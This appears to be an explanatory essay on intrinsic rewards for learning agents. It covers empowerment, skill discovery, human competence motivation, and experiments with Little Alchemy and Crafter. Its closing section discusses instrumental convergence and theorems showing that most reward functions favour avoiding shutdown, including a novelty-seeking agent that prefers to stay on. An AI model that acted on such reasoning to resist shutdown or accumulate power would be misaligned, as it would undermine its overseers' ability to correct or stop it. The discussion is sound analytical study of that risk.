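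A desire can also disappear without being satisfied. Someone who takes a pill that suppresses hunger stops wanting dinner without having eaten it. Metoyer tested something similar in agents that had needs to pick up objects and open doors as well as to explore. When the agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero, only 2 of 80 learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Most agents with the reset never learned any clear pattern of behavior, although their needs stayed low. The best strategy would have been to use the reset once or twice and still complete the task, so the agents failed because of how they learned. When each use of the reset carried a penalty of 0.1 points, all 20 agents learned the task, though Metoyer tested this in only one setting.

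The reset satisfies such an agent if the agent wants its needs to be low. If it wants new views, the reset removes the desire without satisfying it, as the pill does. One could test which it wants by offering it a choice between a new view and a reset that lowered the need by the same amount. Most hungry people would choose dinner over the pill, but Metoyer's formula rewards the new view and the reset equally.

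## Empowerment: a reward for control

Empowerment depends on how much an agent could influence what happens next, whereas the bonuses described so far depend on what it observes, predicts or remembers. A prisoner who moves to an unfamiliar cell sees plenty of new things but has little empowerment, because few of his actions make much difference. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one.

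### Actions as messages

The measure comes from information theory. A channel turns a sender's input into a receiver's output, and its capacity is the most information, in bits, that it can reliably carry per use when the sender chooses inputs in the best way. A lamp that the sender can turn on or off carries 1 bit, and a lamp that the sender can set to any of four colours carries 2. A lamp that flickers at random regardless of what the sender does carries none.

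In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed treating an agent's surroundings as a channel of this kind. The agent's actions are the input, and the state that results is the output. Starting from state s, the empowerment of a sequence of n actions is

E(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing the actions, and I is the mutual information between the actions and the resulting state. For a single action, the mutual information is

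I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about S′ when they know only how often the agent takes each action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they learn which action the agent took. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment reflects how many distinct states the agent "can reliably steer the world into".

These are some examples for a single action, in bits:

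| Situation | Uncertainty about the outcome | Uncertainty left once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open square of a grid | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |
| Corner of the grid | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Two-way switch that misfires one time in ten | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Remote that brings up one of 1,000 pictures at random | 5.98 | 4.98 | about 1 |
| Remote with a button for each of 1,000 pictures | 9.97 | 0 | 9.97 |

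The grid is like one that Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) used for their experiments in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. The agent can move in four directions or wait. In the open, the five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and have the same result as waiting, which leaves three outcomes and log₂ 3 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. With two steps, the agent can reach 13 squares from the open and 6 from the corner, so its empowerment rises to 3.70 and 2.58 bits.

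The agent with the faulty switch gets the light it chose 90% of the time but has only about half a bit of empowerment. If the switch misfired half the time, the agent would have none. If it misfired every time, the agent would have a full bit again, because the light would depend entirely on its choice. To use this control, the agent would have to know that the switch worked in reverse, but the formula doesn't require that knowledge.

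With the random remote, the agent can change the picture but can't choose which one appears. The randomness adds about 5 bits to both uncertainties and cancels out, so this reward gives an agent little reason to keep watching a noisy television. The remote with 1,000 buttons is a bigger problem. Belikov describes how an agent could get stuck flipping a switch with many settings, or writing random symbols in a notebook because each symbol is a lasting trace of what it did. Two agents could also maintain each other's empowerment indefinitely by exchanging meaningless messages, as long as each replied predictably.

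### What an agent could do, thinks it could do and does

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, calculate empowerment for an agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock. The two arrangements are equally likely, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which one the agent is in. An agent that enters an arm can't leave it. At the start, going left and going right both bring cheese or a shock with equal probability, so they count as one action. Visiting the cue is a second, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. In an arm, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Once the agent has seen the cue, all three actions have different and predictable results, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

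Seeing the cue changes nothing in the maze. Someone who already knew where the cheese was would calculate the agent's empowerment as 1.58 bits from the start. Everyday talk about ability has the same ambiguity. A man who doesn't know a safe's combination can turn the dial to the right numbers, but most people would say that he can't open it. Wilson and colleagues call the figure based on how the world really works objective empowerment, and the one based on the agent's beliefs subjective empowerment. They would prefer to measure "true empowerment", what the agent can actually bring about given its errors and its goals, but they have no workable definition of it. If a man believes that pushing a switch up turns the light on, when in fact it turns the light off, his objective and subjective empowerment are both 1 bit, but he turns the light off whenever he tries to turn it on.

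Both figures also depend on which outcomes count as different. In a standard version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has seen the cue. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) handles this by adding a "sensor" to the formula to select which parts of the future state the agent is to control.

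These figures describe what the agent could do, not what it does. Wilson and colleagues borrow an example from Polani, in which a footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball almost anywhere but will only shoot, so his potential empowerment is high and his actual empowerment is low. By the same reasoning, an agent that always goes to the cue and then to the cheese has an actual empowerment of zero, because an observer could predict every move. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the policy that achieves the maximum in the formula to score a state, not to predict behaviour.

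*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between being in control and exerting it. A hiker at the top of a peak is in control, because many trails lead down from it, and exerts control by picking one and walking down. An agent rewarded for its potential empowerment behaves like a hiker who stays at the top. In one of the paper's grids, such an agent picked up a key that opened some closed-off areas, then settled in the middle of the enlarged space.

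### Acting blind and reacting

Klyubin and colleagues' formula covers sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance, so it can understate the agent's control. Suppose the wiring of a light switch reverses at random every minute, and an indicator shows the current wiring. An agent that must decide in advance whether to push the switch up or down has no influence over the light, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that looks at the indicator first can always get the light it chooses, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

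Letting the agent react creates a new problem, which Belikov illustrates with cards. A dealer lays random cards on a table, and a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. Anyone who looks at the cards afterwards can work out every wave, so the mutual information between the waves and the final state of the table is 1 bit per card. Yet the robot had no effect on the cards. Philippe Capdepuy's definition, which Abel and colleagues adopt, avoids this by using directed information:

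I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next observation beyond what earlier observations already reveal. The robot's waves add nothing, because they only repeat what the cards already on the table show.

One-step empowerment can also miss control. In another of Belikov's examples, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, then sees a 1 if its choices differed and a 0 if they matched. An observer who knows only one of the choices can't predict the result any better, so one-step empowerment is zero throughout. Two-step empowerment is 1 bit, because the two choices together determine the result.

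### Guessing the action from its result

In a small world, a standard algorithm can calculate channel capacity almost exactly. In larger ones, researchers turn the formula round. Mutual information is also equal to the uncertainty about the action minus the uncertainty that remains once an observer has seen the result. Belikov shows how to use this as a reward. An inverse model q, like the one in Pathak's agent, guesses which action led from state s to state s′, and the agent receives

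i = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take that action. The reward is high when the action was hard to predict beforehand but easy to identify afterwards.

Suppose the agent in the grid chooses its five actions equally often. In the open, a perfect guesser always identifies the action, and the reward is log₂ 5, the full 2.32 bits. In the corner, three of the actions leave the agent where it is and the guesser can't tell them apart, so the average reward is 1.37 bits. Empowerment there is 1.58 bits, which the agent could reach only by choosing those three actions less often. A worse guesser would lower the average further. The method therefore gives a lower bound on empowerment.

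Guessing whole sequences of actions soon becomes impractical, because even ten steps in the grid allow nearly 10 million sequences. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende trained a network to guess them in 2015, but it succeeded mainly in small environments. Karol Gregor and colleagues replaced the sequences with skills, which are policies that can react to events. The program picks a skill at random, the agent carries it out, and a second network guesses the skill from the outcome. Both the agent and the second network are trained to make the guess correct. If the network can always tell which of eight skills the agent is using, the outcome carries 3 bits of information about the skill.

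This approach is now called skill discovery. One of its best-known methods is DIAYN (*Diversity Is All You Need*), which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019. It rewards each skill for visiting states from which the network can identify it, so different skills end up visiting different states. But in skill discovery the agent usually starts from the same place every time, and it has no reason to move to a place where it would have more skills to choose from.

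### Training agents to seek control

Schneider and colleagues tested whether seeking empowerment prepares an agent for later tasks. They calculated the empowerment of every square in their grid and trained agents to go where it was high. They then trained the same agents to reach particular goals. One difficulty was how far ahead to look. Over 32 steps, an agent can get almost anywhere from anywhere, so nearly every square has the same score. Their solution was to add up empowerment over all horizons, giving the longer ones less weight:

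E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λ·E₂(s) + λ²·E₃(s) + …

where Eₖ is k-step empowerment and λ is 0.95.

Schneider and colleagues did 835 training runs with each of two simpler learning algorithms, together covering every possible goal. With REINFORCE, one of the oldest and simplest algorithms for training a policy, the prepared agents learned clearly faster than agents that started from scratch. The advantage was smaller with an actor-critic algorithm, and there was no clear advantage with PPO, a more advanced one. The researchers suspect that the preparation steadies learning, which PPO already does by other means. If so, the benefit came more from easier training than from the control the agents had gained.

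*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with *The Geometry of Empowerment*, applies the idea to larger worlds. It uses two policies in turn. The first moves around for 100 steps. The program then draws a skill at random, and the second policy carries it out for several hundred more steps. A network learns to identify the skill from where it started and where it led, and the second policy earns reward for making the skill identifiable. The program estimates the starting state's empowerment as the average score it expects from eight random skills. The first policy earns that estimate as its reward, so it learns to go to places from which many recognizable skills are possible.

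One test used a simulated four-legged robot in a walled arena with a ball. When every feature counted as an outcome, including the robot's joints, the first policy moved the robot to the middle of the arena, and the skills then moved it in different directions. The first policy instead moved the robot to the ball when only the ball's position counted, and the skills had it kick the ball in different directions. With an earlier method, the robot sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the robot could do less with it.

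They also trained agents in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. With no reward from the game, the agents unlocked 7 or 8 achievements per episode after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agents with only intrinsic rewards. The new agents gathered materials, built a crafting table and made tools with it. Early in training, they built a shelter of plants and tables when enemies came at night. Agents rewarded just for staying alive learned to survive but not to make more complicated things.

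In Crafter, the researchers counted only the agent's inventory as an outcome. They left out health and hunger because precise control over them would include skills such as lowering one's own health. This steered the agent towards collecting and making things, which is also what many of the achievements consist of, so the count of achievements is an imperfect measure of empowerment. It is also imperfect because, in one variant without a correction to the skill reward, the agents passed nine achievements although their scores were no longer valid estimates of empowerment.

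Where positions vary continuously, the estimates can also grow without any real increase in control. If a robot can place a ball anywhere along a line and its sensor becomes ten times more precise, its empowerment rises by about 3.3 bits, although it can do nothing new. Ji and colleagues found that their network could identify skills that barely changed anything, which raised the estimates. They added random noise to the network's inputs so that only larger differences would help it identify skills.

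*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that, in a world with a finite number of states that are all equally likely to be rewarding, an agent's ability to adapt to a new reward has a guaranteed minimum that rises with its empowerment. But a state with more empowerment can still leave the agent less prepared. Suppose one drinks machine reliably serves tea or coffee. Another serves tea, coffee or cocoa, but 20% of the time it gives one of the two wrong drinks at random. The reliable machine offers 1 bit of empowerment and the other only 0.66. Yet a customer who is equally likely to want any of the three drinks will get the right one 67% of the time from the reliable machine and 80% of the time from the other. The paper also proves that, in continuous worlds, a state can have unlimited empowerment and be almost no help in earning a reward that varies smoothly from place to place.

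### Control against learning

Abel and colleagues define a counterpart to empowerment called plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They use the same kind of formula as for empowerment, but measure influence from observations to actions. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment over it. If Alice and Bob are playing poker, having more chips lets Alice make more different bets, so Bob's play can depend more on hers.

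They also prove that empowerment and plasticity are in tension. Over any stretch of time, an agent's total of the two can't exceed a limit set by how many actions and observations are possible. In their example, a mouse lives in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the left end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the light is on. The levers become more reliable toward the right end, where the mouse controls the light completely. An agent seeking empowerment would go to the right end, where the light shows only what the agent has chosen, while an agent with a bonus for prediction error would stay at the left end.

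This is consistent with the T-maze, where Wilson and colleagues show that learning from the cue increases empowerment. The agent in the maze learns from the cue what its own actions will do, while the mouse can't use what it learns from the coin tosses. The limit also applies only within a single stretch of time, so an agent can learn now and have more control later.

Plasticity is not quite the same as the ability to learn. By Abel and colleagues' definition, an agent has no plasticity in a world without randomness, even while it is learning its way around a new maze, because the maze could not have responded differently. They accept that this is puzzling and suggest also measuring how observations affect the agent's memory or beliefs.

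### Options, their use or a high score

The first policy in *Scaling Empowered Agents* is the best candidate for an agent that wants to have options. Ji and colleagues describe it as building up empowerment, which the skills then use. But the agent never decides to start using it, because the program switches policies at a fixed step. Most people who save money want it at least partly for what it will buy, and eventually they buy something. The first policy's reward favours keeping options over using them, even when using them would achieve an obvious goal.

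The skill policy does use the agent's options, but its reward doesn't favor any particular result. When it kicks the ball to the left, it earns reward because the network can identify which skill it is using. If the network had learned to associate that skill with the right, the policy would earn just as much by kicking the ball to the right.

Both policies receive a score that a network calculates, and the score can be wrong. Suppose the button at a pedestrian crossing isn't connected to anything, and the light is green half the time at random. An agent presses the button twice and sees green both times, then waits twice and sees red both times. If it treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, it will estimate that it has 1 bit of control over the light, although it has none. That exact result is rare, but smaller coincidences are common. On average, an agent that tried each option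 twice would estimate about 0.29 bits. The errors don't cancel out, because the true value is zero and an estimate of empowerment can't be negative. An agent that goes wherever its estimate is highest will also tend to choose places where chance has inflated the estimate most.

More experience would correct this mistake, but the agent has to press the button to get it. An agent that earns reward merely for being near a button it could press might never press it. Ji and colleagues' agent is less likely to have this problem because the program makes it try out skills from the places it reaches.

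An agent that tracks its own uncertainty can expect to gain empowerment by checking what its actions do. Suppose it thinks the button is equally likely to control the light completely or to do nothing. Averaged over the two possibilities, the light turns green 75% of the time if the agent presses the button and 25% of the time if it waits, which gives a subjective empowerment of 0.19 bits. If the agent opens the box and looks at the wires, it will end up with either 1 bit or none, an average of 0.5 bits, so it should open the box. An agent with a single best guess about the button would expect to gain nothing by looking.

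An agent that checks the wires may want control or a high score, since it can expect checking to bring more of both. A better test would be to offer to alter the agent's world model so that it became certain the button worked. An agent that judged the offer by its present beliefs would have no reason to accept, because the change wouldn't make the button any more likely to work. An agent that predicted the score it would calculate afterwards would expect 1 bit and accept. Both agents use the same formula for empowerment, but only the one that turns down the offer behaves as if it wanted control.

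## Human competence motivation compared with empowerment

Psychologists described a human desire for control long before Klyubin and colleagues measured control in bits. Barto quotes Karl Groos, who wrote in a 1901 book on play that we demand "to be ourselves the producers of effects". Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) recount that Robert Woodworth stressed the "pleasure of being a cause". In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) combined ideas like these into a single motive, which he called effectance motivation. Empowerment resembles a formula for this motive but differs from it in several ways.

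### What hunger, sex and fear leave out

Hull had explained behaviour by bodily needs, while psychoanalysts, according to Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White*, concentrated on sex and aggression. White thought neither could explain what children and animals do when nothing is wrong. A toddler who is fed, rested and unafraid bangs a spoon on a tray, drops it and looks to see where it went. Wikiversity's *Effectance motivation* (2021) lists anxiety reduction among the explanations White found inadequate. Anxiety might explain why a toddler inspects a strange object placed in front of her, but not why she goes looking for one.

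White grouped exploring, handling things and activity itself under competence, by which he meant dealing effectively with one's surroundings. He wrote that the urge "regularly occupies the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". Play doesn't end in a reward such as food, so White placed its reward in the activity itself, as a feeling of efficacy, the sense of having an effect. Because that feeling comes at once, it can motivate a child to build competence over years without knowing that this is the purpose.

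Barto, whose work on learning agents draws on White, contrasts White's view with Schmidhuber's view that intrinsic motivation exists to improve a world model. A spectator may predict exactly where a tennis serve will land and still be unable to return it. On White's view, she lacks what matters, a set of skills she can reuse for many purposes.

### Competence without autonomy

Deci and Ryan (2000) treat competence as one of three psychological needs, alongside relatedness, or closeness to other people, and autonomy, the sense that one's actions are one's own choice. The case for separating autonomy from competence goes back to three experiments that Deci published in 1971. In the best known, Deci paid some students to work on puzzles while others worked unpaid, then timed how long they continued when they were free to do something else. The paid students tended to spend less time on the puzzles.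 *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) gives Deci's interpretation, that a reward undermines intrinsic motivation when people feel controlled by it, as if they were being bought.

Payment did not make the students worse at puzzles, so a loss of competence cannot explain the result. A loss of empowerment cannot explain it either. A paid student can still solve the puzzle or leave it, and can now also decide whether to earn a dollar, so her actions have at least as many distinguishable results as before. If Deci is right, people care about why they are acting as well as what they can bring about. But the experiment does not prove that autonomy is a need, because an unpaid puzzle may look like a poor deal to someone who has just been paid for one.

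### Four differences

Some designers have tried to capture competence more directly. In the competence-based models that Oudeyer and Kaplan describe, an agent sets goals for itself and compares them with what it achieves. One such bonus is competence progress:

i = C_recent(g) − C_earlier(g)

where C(g) is the share of attempts in which the agent reaches goal g. It is the counterpart, for skills, of the bonus for learning progress. It removes some of the differences between empowerment and human motivation but not others.

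Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, so that kicking made the mobile move. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three-month-old babies kicked to move it, and that in similar studies babies went on acting even when they only glanced at the result. A baby attached to the mobile has 1 bit of empowerment whether she kicks or not, so the standard formula, which measures the control she has rather than the control she uses, gives her no reason to kick. A reward for the information that her actual behaviour conveys would give her a reason to kick some of the time. If she kicks half the time, the mobile's movements convey 1 bit per step about what she did. If she kicks nine times in ten, they convey 0.47 bits, and if she never stops, none. In a more recent experiment, babies did alternate between kicking and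 lying still, although the mobile moved less when they lay still. Competence progress would also make a baby kick, but only while she was getting better at it, whereas people go on enjoying activities such as cycling long after they have stopped improving.

Empowerment and competence progress favor different levels of challenge. Suppose a player can throw a ring at a peg or keep hold of it. If she never misses, she has 1 bit of control over whether the ring lands on the peg. She has 0.32 bits at a distance where she succeeds half the time, and 0.05 bits where she succeeds one time in ten. An agent seeking empowerment would stand next to the peg, where most people would soon be bored. A player seeking competence progress would move back to a distance where her success rate is rising, since it stays at 100% close to the peg and at zero from across the street.

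This fits human behaviour better, though not perfectly. *Leveling up fun* found that when people decided how long to stay with each part of a guessing game, they seemed to consider how fast they were learning and how the difficulty compared with what they had expected. Records of people playing Super Mario Maker suggested that players also just like to succeed. On the other side, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, cite work by David Melnikoff and colleagues that links empowerment to flow, the feeling of effortless mastery that psychologists usually associate with a well-chosen challenge. These findings could be reconciled if people want to gain control and moderately hard tasks are where they can gain it. A formula that treats the agent's abilities as fixed would not capture this. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025)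 similarly criticizes agents that maximize empowerment because they often assume a fixed world model and ignore how exploring might change it.

Babies in a 1972 study by John Watson smiled and cooed when their own movements reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect occurred independently of them. Empowerment is also higher in the first case, because it measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens. But a child who can press a button to summon her father to finish her jigsaw controls whether it gets finished as fully as a child who can do it herself, and the formula gives both of them 1 bit. Many children would still push the father's hand away. Rewarding competence progress doesn't capture this preference for doing it themselves either, because pressing the button also reaches the goal of a finished jigsaw. The designer would have to include the means in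 the goal, for example by counting only pieces that the child placed herself.

Suppose a woman can have one of two travel permits. The first lets her visit only the country where her sister lives, and the second lets her visit eight countries where she knows nobody. Counting staying at home as an option, the first gives her 1 bit of empowerment and the second 3.17 bits, yet she may well choose the first. Ji and colleagues met a version of this problem when they left health and hunger out of the outcomes their agents could seek to control. Competence progress also ignores how much an outcome matters, so learning to hop backwards is rewarded as much as learning to read if success rises equally fast. A designer can give some outcomes more weight than others, but neither formula determines what the weights should be.

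### Players of Little Alchemy 2

Despite these differences, people might explore as if they were seeking empowerment. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked for this in records from 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2 online. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines them two at a time to make new elements. For example, fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. There are 720 elements in total, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. Players received no payment or other outside reward, and on average they tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements.

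The researchers measured an element's empowerment by the number of elements it can help make. "Human" leads to 83 others and "alien" to one. This measure counts future options rather than channel capacity, but the idea is similar. Players do not know the recipes, so the researchers trained neural networks on the meanings of the words and part of the recipe list to estimate which combinations would work and what they would produce. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. The model that best described the choices combined empowerment (weight 0.38) with a preference for elements the player had seldom used (weight 0.22). Players also tended to keep playing after making an element with many uses, whereas recent success in itself made them slightly more likely to stop.

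Besides favoring empowerment, players strongly tended to reuse whatever they had just used, partly because elements stay on the screen after a failed combination. In an analysis that controlled for the chance that a combination would work, the weight on empowerment was 0.12, so part of the original effect probably reflects players preferring combinations that were likely to work.

Brändle and colleagues then recruited about 100 people for each of two smaller versions of the game. One kept the familiar names and pictures. The other had the same recipes but scrambled the pictures and used nonsense names such as "Fold" and "Vode". With meaningful names, the weight on empowerment was 0.30 and people found 89 elements on average. With nonsense names, the researchers found no preference for empowering elements, and people found 28 on average. The second group may still have cared about having options,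 but they had no way to tell which elements would provide them.

A player who only wants to discover as many elements as possible also has good reason to make "human" before "alien", so the results fit a derived desire for options as well as a basic one. An experimenter could separate the two by telling players that they had one combination left. Someone who wanted options only for the discoveries they lead to would then stop preferring "human".

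### Gopnik's proposal

In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, Alison Gopnik says she thinks empowerment explains how children learn about causes, and presents it as a way to connect reinforcement learning with theories in which children test causal hypotheses. She starts from the view that X causes Y if changing X would change Y, so discovering a cause is much like discovering an action with a predictable result. She argues that an accurate causal model necessarily increases a person's empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model. For example, a child who waves a stick and notices that it moves whatever it touches gains both a more accurate causal model and more empowerment.

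Theories of causal learning face the problem that there are far too many hypotheses to check one by one. The proposal would ease this problem, since a child who looks for actions that make a systematic difference doesn't have to search them all. It also fits an experiment with two-year-olds that Yiu and colleagues describe. The children watched a hand push a toy car into a block, which made a light come on. When asked to make the light come on, they pushed the car into the same block. If they had instead seen the car move by itself, they looked expectantly towards the light but did not push the car.

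Causal knowledge doesn't always increase control, though, so "necessarily" is too strong. Someone who learns that the moon causes the tides gains no control over them, and someone who learns that the button at a crossing is disconnected finds that she has less control than she thought. Yiu and colleagues answer the tides case by allowing interventions that nobody could carry out, but then causal knowledge no longer guarantees that anyone can do more. Empowerment can also increase through something other than causal learning. An engineer who fits a car with an accelerator pedal increases the driver's empowerment by changing the car, not just by understanding it.

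Yiu and colleagues tested the idea on 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, using three imaginary machines that made stars. The first made the same size of star whichever slot a person used. The second made a large, medium or small star to match the slot. The third made the three sizes at random. The researchers then added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star. The slot on the matching machine was chosen by 81% of adults and 46% of children, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 75% of adults and 49% of children chose the matching one.

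When the choice is among the three original slots, the matching machine offers 1.58 bits of empowerment and the other two offer none. Yet people chose the constant machine more often than the random one for making new things, perhaps because a reliable machine is useful to anyone who wants the size it makes. When the researchers asked which machine people would keep to play with, the random one became more popular. Adults still mostly chose the matching machine, but the children divided almost evenly among the three. A desire for control for its own sake should be easiest to see in play, so this result counts against the idea that it dominates children's play. People preferred control most clearly in the tests that gave them something to make.

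### Exploring without a score, and exploring for a bonus

Lidayan and colleagues let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, the survival game that Ji and colleagues used, for up to 20 minutes with no stated aim or visible score. Adults got further than both the children and agents trained on intrinsic rewards, even though each agent had a million steps. In both age groups, people who unlocked more achievements also had higher empowerment and visited a wider variety of states. Information gain correlated with achievement only in adults.

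These correlations are weaker evidence for a motive than they appear. The researchers calculated empowerment from what each player had experienced, treated untried actions as giving no control, and added the results over all states. A player who explores thoroughly for any reason will therefore tend to have a higher empowerment score. Agents with a novelty bonus scored higher than the children, although nobody had rewarded them for empowerment. The researchers did not train any agents to seek empowerment, because calculating it at that scale required too much computation.

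The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as "I need to mine some stuff", unlocked more achievements per game (a correlation of 0.8). The sample is tiny, and keen players may talk more about their plans. But if the result holds up, it favours accounts of competence based on self-set goals, since empowerment does not require an agent to choose a goal.

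Dai and Gopnik, in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, tested whether people who seek empowerment learn more. In their first experiment, 40 adults spent up to ten minutes combining coloured objects to work out a hidden rule, then predicted the results of new combinations. An increase of one standard deviation in an action's empowerment raised the odds of choosing it by 49%, compared with 12% for information gain. Only empowerment also predicted who did well on the test. In a second experiment, people built objects to find out which features set off an unreliable detector. Both measures predicted their choices and accuracy, and empowerment was again the stronger predictor. But participants knew their task was to find the rule. Better performance could also earn a bonus of up to $1 or $1.50, so they had a reason to look for actions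 with clear effects whether or not they enjoyed being in control.

### Language models at the same game

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, gave Little Alchemy 2 to four language models released in 2024. Each model received the rules, its current elements and a record of its attempts, and had 500 turns. These are the average numbers of elements they found:

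| Player | Elements found in 500 turns |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 177 |

The three weaker models gave almost no weight to empowerment and mainly favoured elements they had used less. Making their choices more random strengthened that preference but did not make them favour empowering elements. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, gave empowerment more weight than people did. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the weaker models' failure is weak evidence about current language models.

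Pan and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the larger Llama model. The signals that best matched its choices and its uncertainty about elements appeared in the first two layers of the network, while the one that best matched empowerment appeared only in layer 72. They conclude that the model chooses before it represents which elements are empowering. Switching off the empowerment signal did reduce the model's already slight preference for empowering elements, so the signal has some influence on the choice despite appearing so late.

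o1 may have succeeded because the prompt asked the models to discover new elements, and empowering elements help with that, as they do for human players. It may also have remembered some of the recipes from its training, since they are easy to find online. Brändle and colleagues' version with nonsense names would help to rule out memory, but it hides which elements are empowering. A better test would invent new elements with meaningful names and new recipes, then offer the model an empowering element on its last turn, when the element could no longer help it discover anything.

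## Would these bonuses make an agent seek power?

An artificial agent could come to seek power by two routes. On the derived route, power helps the agent get something else, such as points, new rooms or knowledge. On the basic route, the agent is rewarded for control itself, as with an empowerment bonus.

An agent can have a derived reason to seek power without any special bonus. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so even a robot that cares only about coffee has a reason to stay switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012, arguing that some means, such as survival and resources, help with so many different goals that we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

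### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power as how well it could do, on average, over many possible goals. A goal here is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state of the world. If V*(s, R) is the highest return the agent could get from state s, then

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

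Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, and its average reward there is 1/2. An agent that can reach either of two states, and stay in the one it prefers, gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With n such states the average is n/(n + 1), while one-step empowerment is log₂ n bits:

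| States the agent can reach and stay in | Power | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6667 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 9.97 |
| 2,000 | 0.9995 | 10.97 |

The two measures rank these situations in the same order but score them differently. Doubling the number of states always adds one bit of empowerment. Doubling adds very little power to an agent that can already choose the best of a thousand states, because a second thousand is unlikely to contain anything much better.

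*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) treats both measures as ways of turning the same incomplete ranking of states into a number. If everything an agent could bring about from one state is also possible from another, the second state ranks at least as high on either measure. Otherwise the two measures can rank the states differently. For example, they might differ on whether a rich person who can't leave the house ranks above a poor person who can travel, because each has options that the other lacks.

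Empowerment can also miss choices that matter to an agent with goals. In an example adapted from Turner and colleagues, a diner has soup or salad, then fish or beef. One restaurant has two set menus, soup with fish and salad with beef, and another lets her combine the dishes freely. The usual formula measures control at a single future moment, so at both restaurants it gives her 1 bit for the starter and 1 bit for the main course. But if the value of each dish is a random number between 0 and 1, the better set menu is worth 1.23 on average, while the best free combination is worth 1.33. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment covering the whole meal might fix this.

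### What most goals favor

The paper's theorems are about "most" goals, meaning most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to states. For example, an agent might have to end up in one of three states, A, B or switched off, which carry rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Being switched off is best in only two of the six possible orders, so most orders favor staying on.

Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind. If one state offers a copy of all the options available in another, then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements give the first state more power than the second as give it less. If two actions lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach otherwise, and one region contains a copy of the other, entering the larger region is at least as likely to be the best move. And if the agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, most arrangements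 of the rewards make it best to avoid shutdown. In a version of Pac-Man without the usual score, for instance, most reward functions favor staying alive, because a living player can still reach thousands of lasting situations, while a dead player has only one.

Sometimes the option that gives an agent less power is better for most goals. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one path keeps three final states open and a second path keeps two. The first path gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two states on the second path, so it is the best choice for only a third of goals. They also caution that their theorems describe perfect policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and that trained agents are rarely perfect.

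The theorems don't strictly apply to a novelty bonus, since they assume a state's reward stays the same, and a novelty bonus shrinks with each visit. But we know what a novelty seeker's goal is, so we don't need to average over possible goals. A switched-off agent enters no new states. If the agent can foresee this and expects to find new states by staying on, avoiding shutdown will earn it more reward. The curious agents that played Atari games learned to avoid dying for a similar reason.

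### How much the theorems predict

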